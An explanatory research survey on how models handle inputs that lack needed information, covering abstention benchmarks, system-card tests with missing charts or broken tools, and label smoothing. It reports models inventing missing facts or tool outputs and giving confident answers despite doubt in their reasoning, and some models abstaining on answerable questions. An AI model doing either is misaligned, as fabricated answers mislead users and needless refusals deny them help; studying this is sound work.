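# Teaching models to express uncertainty when the input lacks enough information

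## What does it mean for an input to lack enough information?

Machine-learning models often receive inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. In one school maths problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres he runs in a week. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. If the sprint length is deleted, the problem still reads like ordinary homework and still has numbers to multiply, but the total could just as well be 900 metres, if each sprint is 100 metres. A model that replies "540" has invented the sprint length. A better reply points out that the length is missing, or asks for it. The original problem comes from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school maths problems. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made 582 incomplete problems from GSM8K by removing one numerical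 condition from each and checking by hand that there was no other way to work out the answer.

Such inputs are common outside the laboratory. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and asked them to write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% called for abstention, meaning any response that does not commit to an answer.

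*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines F(c, q) as the set of answers that a context c supports for a question q. The input is answerable if this set has exactly one member and insufficient otherwise. For the complete sprint problem, the set is {540}. In an earlier version of the definition, from Fan and colleagues, the set holds only answers that the premises logically entail. The damaged problem then supports no answer, because no figure follows from "3 sprints, 3 times a week". If the set instead holds every answer compatible with the premises, the damaged problem supports every positive number. The problem is insufficient on both readings, because an empty set and a set with more than one member both fail the requirement of exactly one answer.

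The missing length is a needed fact, meaning that the input doesn't determine the answer without it. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) formalize this idea in *QuestBench* by writing a problem as variables, constraints and a target. For example, suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The target is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₁ = 1 and x₀ is unknown. The needed fact is x₀, because learning it determines y. They distinguish this from semantic ambiguity, where a sentence has several readings and each reading has its own answer. A definition based on the number of possible answers covers both cases, and a model that must decide whether to reply is in much the same position in either.

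It is harder to decide what counts as support. Strict entailment is too demanding a standard, since it would rule out the sprint problem, which never states that James finishes his sprints. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the context allow a plausible and definite answer. In one of its examples, the context is "Ali lives in Paris" and the question is which country Ali lives in. The paper classes this context as insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, but sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Many readers would have answered "France" without the added detail, and they would nearly always have been right. Whether a context is sufficient therefore depends on how much a model may rightly assume, and datasets differ on this.

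Memory also makes it harder to separate sufficient inputs from insufficient ones. When the context was insufficient, the leading models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered correctly 35–62% of the time, partly because they recalled the answers from training. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) removed the passage behind a question about which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50, and GPT-4o mini kept correctly answering "Denver Broncos". Training a model to say "I don't know" in such a case would teach it to withhold a correct answer it can recall.

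### Four reasons to abstain

At least four situations call for abstention, and datasets often mix them:

- The question omits something. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, an owner whose dog has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight.
- The supplied context omits something. A passage describes a battle but never gives the date that the question asks for.
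- Nobody knows the answer. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, cite the question whether people invented mathematics or discovered it.
- This particular model does not know. The fact is on record somewhere, but training did not leave it in the model.

Each case has a different remedy. Adding a sentence to the input can complete a question or passage, and more training data or a search engine can fill a gap in a model's knowledge. No remedy is available yet for a question that nobody can answer. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) stress in *Position* that training a model on more facts cannot solve the problem of missing input, since a model that had learned every fact in the world would still not know the dog's weight. The subject here is incomplete questions and passages, and the other two cases matter where a training method or test mixes them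 in.

They are easily mixed in, because a model can look unsure for any of the four reasons. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, therefore separates whether a query is answerable from how confident the model is in its response. A model may be unsure about a hard problem that contains all the information needed, or confident when the evidence is missing. In van Buuren's study, for example, a model was asked what AFC stands for without the passage about American football, and it settled on the Asian Football Confederation.

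### The right answer when a fact is missing

It is tempting to think that a model without enough information should treat all answers as equally likely. Usually it should not. Let x be what the model can see, m the value of the missing fact, and y the answer. The correct probability of y is an average over the values that m could take:

P(y | x) = Σₘ P(m | x) · P(y | m, x)

Each term is the probability of y if the missing fact had the value m, weighted by how likely that value is given the input x. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) derives the formula, with an integral in place of the sum, by writing P(y | x) as P(y, x) / P(x), splitting the numerator by the values of m, factoring each piece into P(y | m, x) · P(m | x) · P(x), and canceling P(x).

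In a medical example, a disease affects 10% of patients, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients, the results are as follows:

| Test result | Patients | Of whom ill | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Negative | 820 | 10 | about 1% |
| Missing | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If the test result is missing, the formula gives 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1.2%, or about 10%, which is the share of ill people among all patients. A model trained to output 50–50 whenever the result is missing would give every untested patient the same probability of illness as one who had tested positive. Similarly, the answer to the sprint problem is nine times an unknown length, and 900 is a better guess than 333 because 100-metre sprints are far more common than 37-metre ones. But 900 is still a guess, and whether to offer it depends on how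 serious a mistake would be as well as on the distribution.

The disease example also shows a case where counting the possible answers isn't useful. Even a positive test result leaves the diagnosis uncertain, so every version of this input allows more than one answer. The input determines only the probability of disease, and removing the test result changes the correct probability.

The calculation assumes that the absence of the result carries no information. Statisticians call a version of this condition "missing at random", meaning that whether a value is missing may depend on what is observed, but not on the missing value itself. This assumption often fails in hospital records. According to *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, doctors may record a test only when they expect an abnormal result, and whether a test took place can predict the outcome better than the result does.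 If doctors skip the test for patients who seem well, the right figure for an untested patient is below 10%. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, warns that a model that exploits such a pattern depends on it continuing, which it may not do once the model is in use and staff learn which variables matter.

Current language models can do this kind of averaging quite well when a prompt asks for probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records with one variable left unstated, such as whether a news source is careful. In separate calls, each model gave the probability of an event directly, the probability of each value of the hidden variable, and the probability of the event given each value. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answers were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the averages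 calculated from the model's other answers. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was several times further off. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were more consistent than accurate. On the log-odds scale that Potash uses, its direct answers were about four times as far from the true probabilities as from its own averages. Every prompt asked for a number, so the study doesn't show whether these models would express doubt in an ordinary reply without being asked.

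### Expressing and measuring uncertainty

A classifier, which assigns inputs to fixed categories, can express uncertainty only by spreading probability more evenly over those categories. A language model can express it in more ways. Its answers can vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly, and it can attach a confidence such as "70% sure", say "I don't know", state what is missing, or ask a clarifying question. Kirchhof and colleagues prefer numbers when another program reads the output, because a program can apply a threshold to them, and words when a person reads it, because words can name the competing answers and what would decide between them.

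An observer can learn the most from a model's clarifying questions, since they have to be about the right fact. A model that asks how many eggs Janet ate has asked about the wrong one. Even a question about a relevant fact can mislead the observer. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a model may ask for something the user has already supplied, merely because people often ask for it in that setting.

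Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers, and it is highest when all answers are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. The patient with a positive test has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Entropy is about 0.1 bits with a negative test and 0.47 with no test, so a patient with a missing result is a less uncertain case than one with a positive result. Van Buuren proposes that uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information. This is correct on average, since knowing the result lowers the expected entropy from 0.47 to about 0.26 bits, but it isn't true for every patient. A training method that raises entropy on every incomplete input will therefore raise it too far on some of them.

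Entropy also reflects how the remaining answers are spread, which the share of the most common answer does not. If a model answers a question ten times, the most common answer has a share of one half both when five answers are identical and the other five all differ, and when the answers split evenly between two. The entropy is 2.2 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. Van Buuren sampled ten answers per question while cutting passages short. On 148 questions that depended on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 with no passage left, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the samples. Entropy rose in this group, as the selection rule required, but it also rose across the full sample of 400.

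The gap between 52% and 5% is a failure of calibration. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time on the answers it gives with 70% confidence. A model that assigns a probability of 10% to every patient in the example, tested or not, is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores every test. Because calibration describes many cases together, a model can be well calibrated over a mixed set of inputs without detecting what any one of them lacks.

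A model can abstain on every input that lacks information by abstaining on everything, but it would then also abstain on inputs it could have answered correctly. Any count of abstentions on damaged inputs therefore needs to be reported with a count of these false refusals on intact ones. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) traces some abstentions on answerable questions to the prompt. Most benchmarks, however, encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Gu and colleagues, whose method makes a model judge answerability before it starts solving, deduct a point in training for abstaining on a complete problem but nothing for answering it wrongly.

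### Missing facts and surface cues

The two counts together don't show why a model abstains. Two models could each abstain on 80 of 100 problems with a number removed and on 5 of 100 intact ones, even though one works out whether the quantities suffice and the other has learned that damaged problems in its training set were usually a few words shorter. The second model relies on a surface cue, which is a feature such as wording, length, topic or format that went with missing information in training but does not make an input insufficient. The two models score the same on a test set built like the training set, but only the first would still tend to abstain on a long problem with a number missing and answer a short complete one.

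The wording of a question can be a very strong cue to whether it is labelled unanswerable. Kamiński and colleagues trained a classifier that sees only word counts to identify unanswerable questions. It scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on a dataset whose compilers took the answerable questions from trivia collections and wrote the unanswerable ones separately. The same kind of classifier scored 0.24, worse than chance, on maths problems that came in nearly identical pairs, one answerable and one not. Word counts cannot show whether a problem has a solution, so the 0.94 measures how differently the two groups of questions were worded. Wu and colleagues report that fine-tuned models also overfit to textual cues. One question in their robot benchmark is who put a vase on a table, which a video shot afterwards cannot answer. A model could learn to abstain on questions of that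 form instead of inspecting the video.

Whether a model learns to notice the missing fact or the cue depends partly on how people train it, and there are six main approaches. Label smoothing gives every wrong class a little probability in the training labels, whatever the input. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give every class equal probability on extra inputs from outside its task. Maximum-entropy training deletes or corrupts the evidence in normal inputs and rewards the model for spreading out its probability on what remains. Unanswerable-question training mixes answerable questions with questions labelled as having no answer in the given material. In refusal tuning, developers find questions that a language model gets wrong and fine-tune it to answer them with "I don't know". Reinforcement learning has the model try out responses and rewards it for abstaining when, for instance,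 a premise is missing. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six recent methods that use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse or to ask for information, including Abstain-R1 and TruthRL.

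## What do models do by default when information is missing?

Most language models answer even when information is missing. AbstentionBench, the source of the question about the dog's prednisone, is a large test of this. Kirichenko and colleagues listed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 in which at least some questions call for abstention, and made three more from standard maths and science tests. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer, alongside others that it should. The benchmark covers six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. Only the last two concern incomplete input.

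To make the three new datasets, the team deleted everything before the final question in each problem. The sprint problem would be reduced to asking how many metres James runs in a week. A gap that size is easier to notice than a single deleted number. The damaged problems are also much shorter than the intact ones, so a model could use length as a superficial cue that information is missing.

A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels each reply as abstention or not, given the question. Caveats and partial answers can count as abstention, as can a plain "I don't know". The labels were right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small differences between models mean little. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstains.

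The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3.1. Recall was nearly perfect for some models on a set of questions that nobody can answer, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters hardly changed average recall. When the models abstained, they were usually right to, so their typical error was answering a question they should have left open.

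Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest. Two pairs of models are a small basis for a general claim, but a further experiment with s1.1 gave a similar result. When the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), it solved more of the answerable problems. However, it abstained no more often on the incomplete GSM8K problems, and less often on another set of unanswerable maths problems.

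The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite final answer, sometimes with invented context. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without causing many more misplaced abstentions. Some of the failure therefore seems to be habit rather than inability, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

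### Missing images and broken tools

Before releasing a model, developers run related tests and publish the results in documents called system cards. OpenAI takes questions about charts from a benchmark called CharXiv, removes the charts, and checks whether the model answers anyway. In another test, the model needs a browsing tool, but the tool doesn't work.

| Model | Failure rate, chart missing | Failure rate, browsing tool broken |
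|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54%, or 89% with a strict output format | 9% |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The earlier card counts responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, while the later one counts any attempt to answer the chart question, so GPT-5's 9% and GPT-5.1's 34% cannot safely be compared.

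Of these models, o3 comes closest to showing the default, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed or a tool disabled, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. The tests closely resemble those training tasks. On AbstentionBench, where the gaps are more varied, OpenAI found that recall improved much less, from 0.44 for o3 to 0.53 for GPT-5.

GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on questions about missing charts, attempting to answer more of them. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict instructions, such as to output only an integer. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer to 88.8% of those prompts and to 54% of prompts with looser instructions, while GPT-5.1 attempted about 34% of both. Whether GPT-5.2 abstained therefore depended partly on how strict the instructions were.

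Newer models do better on plain gaps like these. Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), scored 93.8% on inputs with missing context, up from 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results. On requests that need a capability the model lacks, the score rose from 61.8% to 84.8%. Earlier models often made up the output of a tool they didn't have, while Mythos Preview said the tool was missing and offered an alternative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which web search is unavailable for a task that would normally require it. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

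A model can correctly answer a question about an image it never received. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that researchers asked GPT-5.1 questions about images without providing the images. The model scored higher when it wasn't told the images were missing than when the researchers asked it to guess. Presumably the wording of the questions hinted at the answers. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give the model credit for them even if it also described an image it had never received.

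### A classifier with the evidence removed

A classifier's uncertainty would appear in its probabilities. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and gives each option a probability. The released version reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and options, and silently drops the rest. To test what it answers when the decisive passage is missing, they gave it documents containing only office boilerplate, such as room bookings and badge rules.

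Given 800 tokens of boilerplate and no evidence, the released model gave its chosen option a mean probability of 0.57. This rose to 0.67 after fine-tuning on short labelled texts and 0.83 after fine-tuning that included long documents. On a three-option sentiment question, the released model chose the same option for 90.7% of the evidence-free documents, and the version fine-tuned on short texts chose the same one every time.

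A model that sees no evidence should fall back on how common each answer is, but the answers Laya defaulted to were often not the common ones. When the evidence came after the point where the input was cut off, the released model was right 26.4% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have scored 35.6%. One possible explanation is that Laya bases its answer on the document as a whole, and a page of room bookings looks unremarkable, but Khan and T did not test this directly.

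Both versions of the model were nearly as confident without the evidence as with it. Across documents of equal length, the released model's mean confidence was 0.57 with or without the evidence, while the version trained on long documents averaged 0.87 with it and 0.82 without. A user who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would still accept 59% of that second version's answers to questions whose evidence it never saw, and 65% of those would be wrong.

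Khan and T point out that Laya computes its probabilities from the shortened text, which doesn't show that anything is missing. But a page of room bookings contains nothing about a hardware fault, and a model could learn to treat that absence as a reason for doubt. Laya had few examples to learn this from, because nearly all the texts used to fine-tune it had a visible answer. Earlier text models also made confident predictions even when researchers had cut questions down to one word.

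### When every option is wrong

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on 194 multiple-choice questions. Language models wrote the questions from Arctic research papers, and no Arctic scientist checked them. Each question comes in two versions, both with an explicit option to abstain. The second version keeps the question's wording but replaces the right answer with a wrong one. The question still has an answer in the source paper, so the test removes the valid option rather than the information, and a model has to know enough about the subject to see that the remaining options are false.

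Even when the right answer was available, the three Claude models abstained on 36–49% of questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63%, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained. Replacing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rise was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 (from 36.1% to 46.9%) and ChatGPT Astra (from 63.0% to 74.1%).

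Some of Astra's abstentions were probably sensible, since the questions are hard and it may not have been able to answer them. But when the right answer was missing, Astra apparently chose a wrong option instead of abstaining on many questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly. The published rates imply that, with the right answer available, it chose that answer about 34% of the time and a wrong option about 3% of the time. With the right answer missing, it chose a wrong option 26% of the time.

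### Underspecified questions

A question can also be incomplete because it doesn't make clear what the user wants. The useful reply is then usually a clarifying question, and models are worse at asking one than at saying that a plainly unanswerable question has no answer. A 2026 competition in SemEval, a series on language processing, included both underspecified and unanswerable questions. Systems had to write the next reply in a conversation, using supplied passages. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets et al., 2026) describes the winning system, in which seven language models each wrote a reply and GPT-4o mini picked the one that the passages best supported. On a scale from 0 to 1 for reply quality, the system scored 0.79 on the 285 answerable questions, 0.37 on the 78 underspecified ones and 1 on the 97 unanswerable ones.

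The perfect score was easy to get because all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. The team's program replaced the reply with "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were empty. Bondarenko and colleagues note that in ordinary use such questions come with irrelevant passages, and a system has to read them to find out that they don't help. The competition therefore exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of question. AbstentionBench supports the same ordering without depending on empty passages, since the models it tested did well on questions that nobody can answer and struggled with underspecified ones.

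The way the winning system chose its replies may also have lowered its score on underspecified questions. GPT-4o mini sometimes passed over a request for clarification in favor of a confident reply that was faithful to the passages but answered a question the user didn't mean to ask. Examples helped more than instructions. One of the seven models, GLM-4.6, scored 0.38 on underspecified questions with four sample conversations in its prompt and 0.34 with carefully revised written instructions.

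Users would find it tiresome if a model asked about every gap. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking only when the answer could change the outcome. To do this, a model must notice that a fact is missing and judge how much it matters.

### Why guessing pays

Models may guess instead of abstaining partly because of right-or-wrong grading, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) criticizes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero.

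A penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile only above a certain confidence. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of three points only above 75%.

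Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show that a model can score higher on accuracy by guessing more. OpenAI tested two models on it without web access. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while the small reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and left about half unanswered. o4-mini had the higher accuracy but made almost three times as many errors.

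A score based on detailed criteria can also rise while a model gets worse at asking for missing information. HealthBench grades health conversations against a list of criteria, and GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% on its consensus version, up from 94.5% for GPT-5.2. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often and was worse at seeking it when information might be missing.

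The incentive to guess affects incomplete problems only indirectly. If a maths problem has no right answer, guessing and abstaining both score zero. But if nearly all the problems in training are complete, abstaining never earns a point on those, and a model that learns to always answer them may also answer incomplete ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked part of this explanation using Tülu 3, a family of models released with a version from each stage of training. Abstention fell after the final stage, which was reinforcement learning on maths and other tasks with checkable answers. Other researchers have also seen refusals fall after reinforcement learning on maths. On questions with missing context, however, recall had already dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model was trained to imitate example conversations and was not rewarded for guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect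 that those examples included few incomplete questions. If so, changing the scoring rule would solve only part of the problem, because the training data would still contain few examples of how to respond when a fact is missing.

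## Does softening the training labels (label smoothing) help?

Label smoothing needs no incomplete training examples, because it changes only the labels on ordinary ones. A classifier usually learns from labels that give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so it can always lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Smoothing takes a small share ε of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

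new label = (1 − ε) × old label + ε/K

With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. A sharp photo of a cat and one too blurred to identify both get a label of 91% cat.

Suppose that class k is correct for a fraction pₖ of the inputs that look like x. The average smoothed label for class k on those inputs is then (1 − ε)pₖ + ε/K. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −Σ tₖ log qₖ, where t is the label and q the model's output. On average, it equals the entropy of the average label plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that label and the output. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. A perfectly fitted model would therefore output:

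qₖ = (1 − ε)pₖ + ε/K

In the earlier medical example, smoothing with ε = 0.1 would leave the chance of disease at 50% after a positive test, but raise it from 10% to 14% with no test and from about 1% to 6% after a negative test. The order of the three cases doesn't change, and anyone who knows ε can recover the original figures. The same holds for any number of classes if confidence means the probability of the top class, because the formula applies the same rule to every probability. Smoothing therefore adds no signal about which inputs lack information.

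### Better accuracy and calibration

Label smoothing can reduce errors. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) collects results in which it cut an image classifier's error rate from 23.1% to 22.8% and a speech recognizer's from 8.9% to 6.7%. The paper also measures expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence.

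| Task | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels | Ordinary labels, rescaled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet images | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The last column shows results for temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's raw scores by a single constant. It did slightly better than smoothing on all three tasks, even though the constant is the same for every input.

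Smoothing can also remove information about the alternatives. It sets the same target for every wrong class, although a toy poodle looks more like a miniature poodle than like a fish. Müller and colleagues saw the effect of this loss when they trained small networks to copy the outputs of larger ones that classify handwritten digits. A large network trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with dropout, another method for reducing overfitting (0.59% against 0.67%). But the small network that copied it made more errors than the one that copied the dropout network (0.91% against 0.74%). The loss matters for incomplete inputs, where a useful output would show which answers are still possible.

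### Telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) directly tested whether label smoothing teaches a model which inputs to be uncertain about. It used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Disagreement among people differs from missing information, but in both cases the model should spread its probability more widely on some inputs than on others.

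Kohli compared the entropy of the model's output with the entropy of the human votes. Their correlation was 0.487 with ordinary labels and between 0.446 and 0.489 across five strengths of label smoothing. Training on the actual vote shares raised it to 0.643, and just three votes per pair gave about half of this gain.

Smoothing that suits ambiguous inputs is too strong for clear ones. With ε = 0.5, the smoothed model's outputs were closer to the human votes than the vote-trained model's on the most ambiguous third of the pairs (a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167), but more than twice as far from them on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). With ε = 0.3, the smoothed model's outputs were equally far from the votes on both thirds.

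### Rejecting the least confident predictions

In selective classification, a system accepts a prediction only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and may pass the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. The risk at a given coverage depends only on how the model's confidence ranks the predictions. If label smoothing lowered confidences without changing their order, adjusting the threshold would undo the effect.

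In practice, smoothing makes the ranking worse. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that several calibration methods, including smoothing, make it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones by their confidence. For *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of image classifier on ImageNet and a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, changing only the strength of smoothing between runs. Smoothing often gave slightly fewer errors when the system accepted every prediction. But as the system rejected more predictions, the smoothed models fell behind, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. On ImageNet, a user who could tolerate errors in only 1% of accepted predictions would have to reject almost everything the smoothed models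 predicted.

The problem grew when Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photos with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object. The models had not been trained on the sketches. The table shows the errors among the most confident 10% of predictions (about 9,090) from one classifier, a ResNet-50.

| Smoothing | Errors on photos | Errors on sketches | Error rate on accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
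| None | 94 | 74 | 6.4% |
| ε = 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 17.8% |
| ε = 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 24.1% |
| ε = 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 27.4% |

The other classifier, a vision transformer, showed the same pattern less strongly, with total errors rising from 125 without smoothing to 548 at ε = 0.3. A sketch still shows the object, so it is unfamiliar rather than lacking information. But a model that becomes relatively more confident on unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to be good at detecting incomplete ones. Ordinary labels also worked better in smaller experiments on film reviews and customer records, though the effect was weaker on the customer records.

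### Why correct predictions lose more confidence

Xia and colleagues explain the damage by looking at single training steps. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. For class k, the gradients are:

- ordinary labels: qₖ − pₖ
- smoothed labels: qₖ − (1 − ε)pₖ − ε/K

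The difference is εpₖ − ε/K. The second term is the same for every class, so it shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The first term pushes each logit down in proportion to the true probability of its class. For the predicted class, that probability is the chance that the prediction is right.

Suppose a model makes two predictions with 90% confidence. The first is of a kind that is right 95% of the time. The second comes from a part of the data that the model fits badly, where it is right only 40% of the time. With ε = 0.1, label smoothing adds a downward push of 0.095 to the first prediction's top logit and 0.04 to the second's. The better prediction loses more confidence, so the worse one moves up the ranking.

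This is compatible with the formula for a perfectly fitted model, because the ranking suffers only where the fit is uneven. The argument compares the two losses one step at a time, so it doesn't prove where training will end up, but it does predict that stronger smoothing will do more harm, which is what happened in the experiments. Xia and colleagues also checked held-out images and found that, among predictions with similar probabilities, the smoothed model's wrong predictions tended to have higher top logits than its right ones. With ordinary labels, the two groups had similar top logits.

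Their proposed fix, logit normalization, uses this difference. The method comes from Cattelan and Silva's *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023). It divides a trained model's logits by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence score. Among predictions with similar probabilities, those with higher top logits get lower scores, so errors that smoothing had moved up the confidence ranking move back down. This brought the smoothed models close to those trained on ordinary labels, which gained little from the method. A developer who cares more about rejecting errors than about a small gain in accuracy could simply use ordinary labels.

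In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) instead change the training to penalize whichever logit is highest, whether or not it belongs to the true class. They show that when a model is wrong, smoothing pushes the logit of the true class further below the logits that already exceed it. On ImageNet, their method raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer to 76.1%, compared with 75.9% for smoothing and 74.2% for ordinary labels. But it still applies the same rule to every input, so it gives the model no examples of missing information.

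Smoothing can also make it harder to detect inputs from outside a classifier's task. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that detection got worse at every strength of smoothing. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that smoothing improved detection when the detector ignored the output probabilities and measured how close an input's internal representation was to those of training examples. Smoothing pulls examples of the same class into tighter clusters, which can make inputs from outside the task easier to detect. A network may therefore contain useful information that its output probabilities don't reflect.

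### Penalizing confident outputs

A related method leaves the labels alone and rewards entropy in the output. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, train on the loss

−log q(y) − βH(q)

where y is the labelled class, H(q) is the entropy of the output and β sets the strength of the penalty. Smoothing amounts to adding the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the output. The confidence penalty reverses the direction, which gives log K − H(q).

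Reversing the direction changes how the method treats unlikely classes. In an example from Pereyra and colleagues, a model classifying an image of a BMW should give "Audi" a higher probability than "carrot". Smoothing sets the same target for both. The penalty has almost no effect on probabilities that are already tiny, so it does less to equalize them.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the penalty cut the error rate from 7.04% to 6.77%, while smoothing cut it to 6.89%, but smoothing did better on one of the speech tests. Like smoothing, the penalty applies to complete inputs as well as incomplete ones. With two classes and β = 1, a perfectly fitted model would give only 78% confidence to an answer that is certain, and the ranking of inputs would again stay the same. Developers can instead apply an entropy term only to inputs with deleted evidence, which trains the model to treat them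 differently from complete inputs.

Label smoothing encourages higher entropy, but some recent work on language models penalizes it. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) does this when fine-tuning on demonstrations that a checker has verified, because giving probability to unacceptable answers doesn't help a model that must produce an acceptable one.

### Smoothing in language models

Label smoothing spreads a probability of ε evenly over a language model's whole vocabulary, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. With ε = 0.1 and the 256,000 tokens of Google's Gemma 2, each wrong token gets a target probability of about one in 2.5 million. A token that begins "I don't know" gets no more than any other wrong token, so smoothing doesn't teach a model to abstain in words.

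Label smoothing can still correct the overconfidence that often follows fine-tuning on instructions. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets and tested them on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Smoothing reduced calibration error in every combination and barely changed accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, calibration error fell from 0.050 to 0.012, while accuracy went from 65.1% to 64.6%. Smoothing helped less in Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that a small network with a large vocabulary cannot easily become overconfident, so there is little for smoothing to correct.

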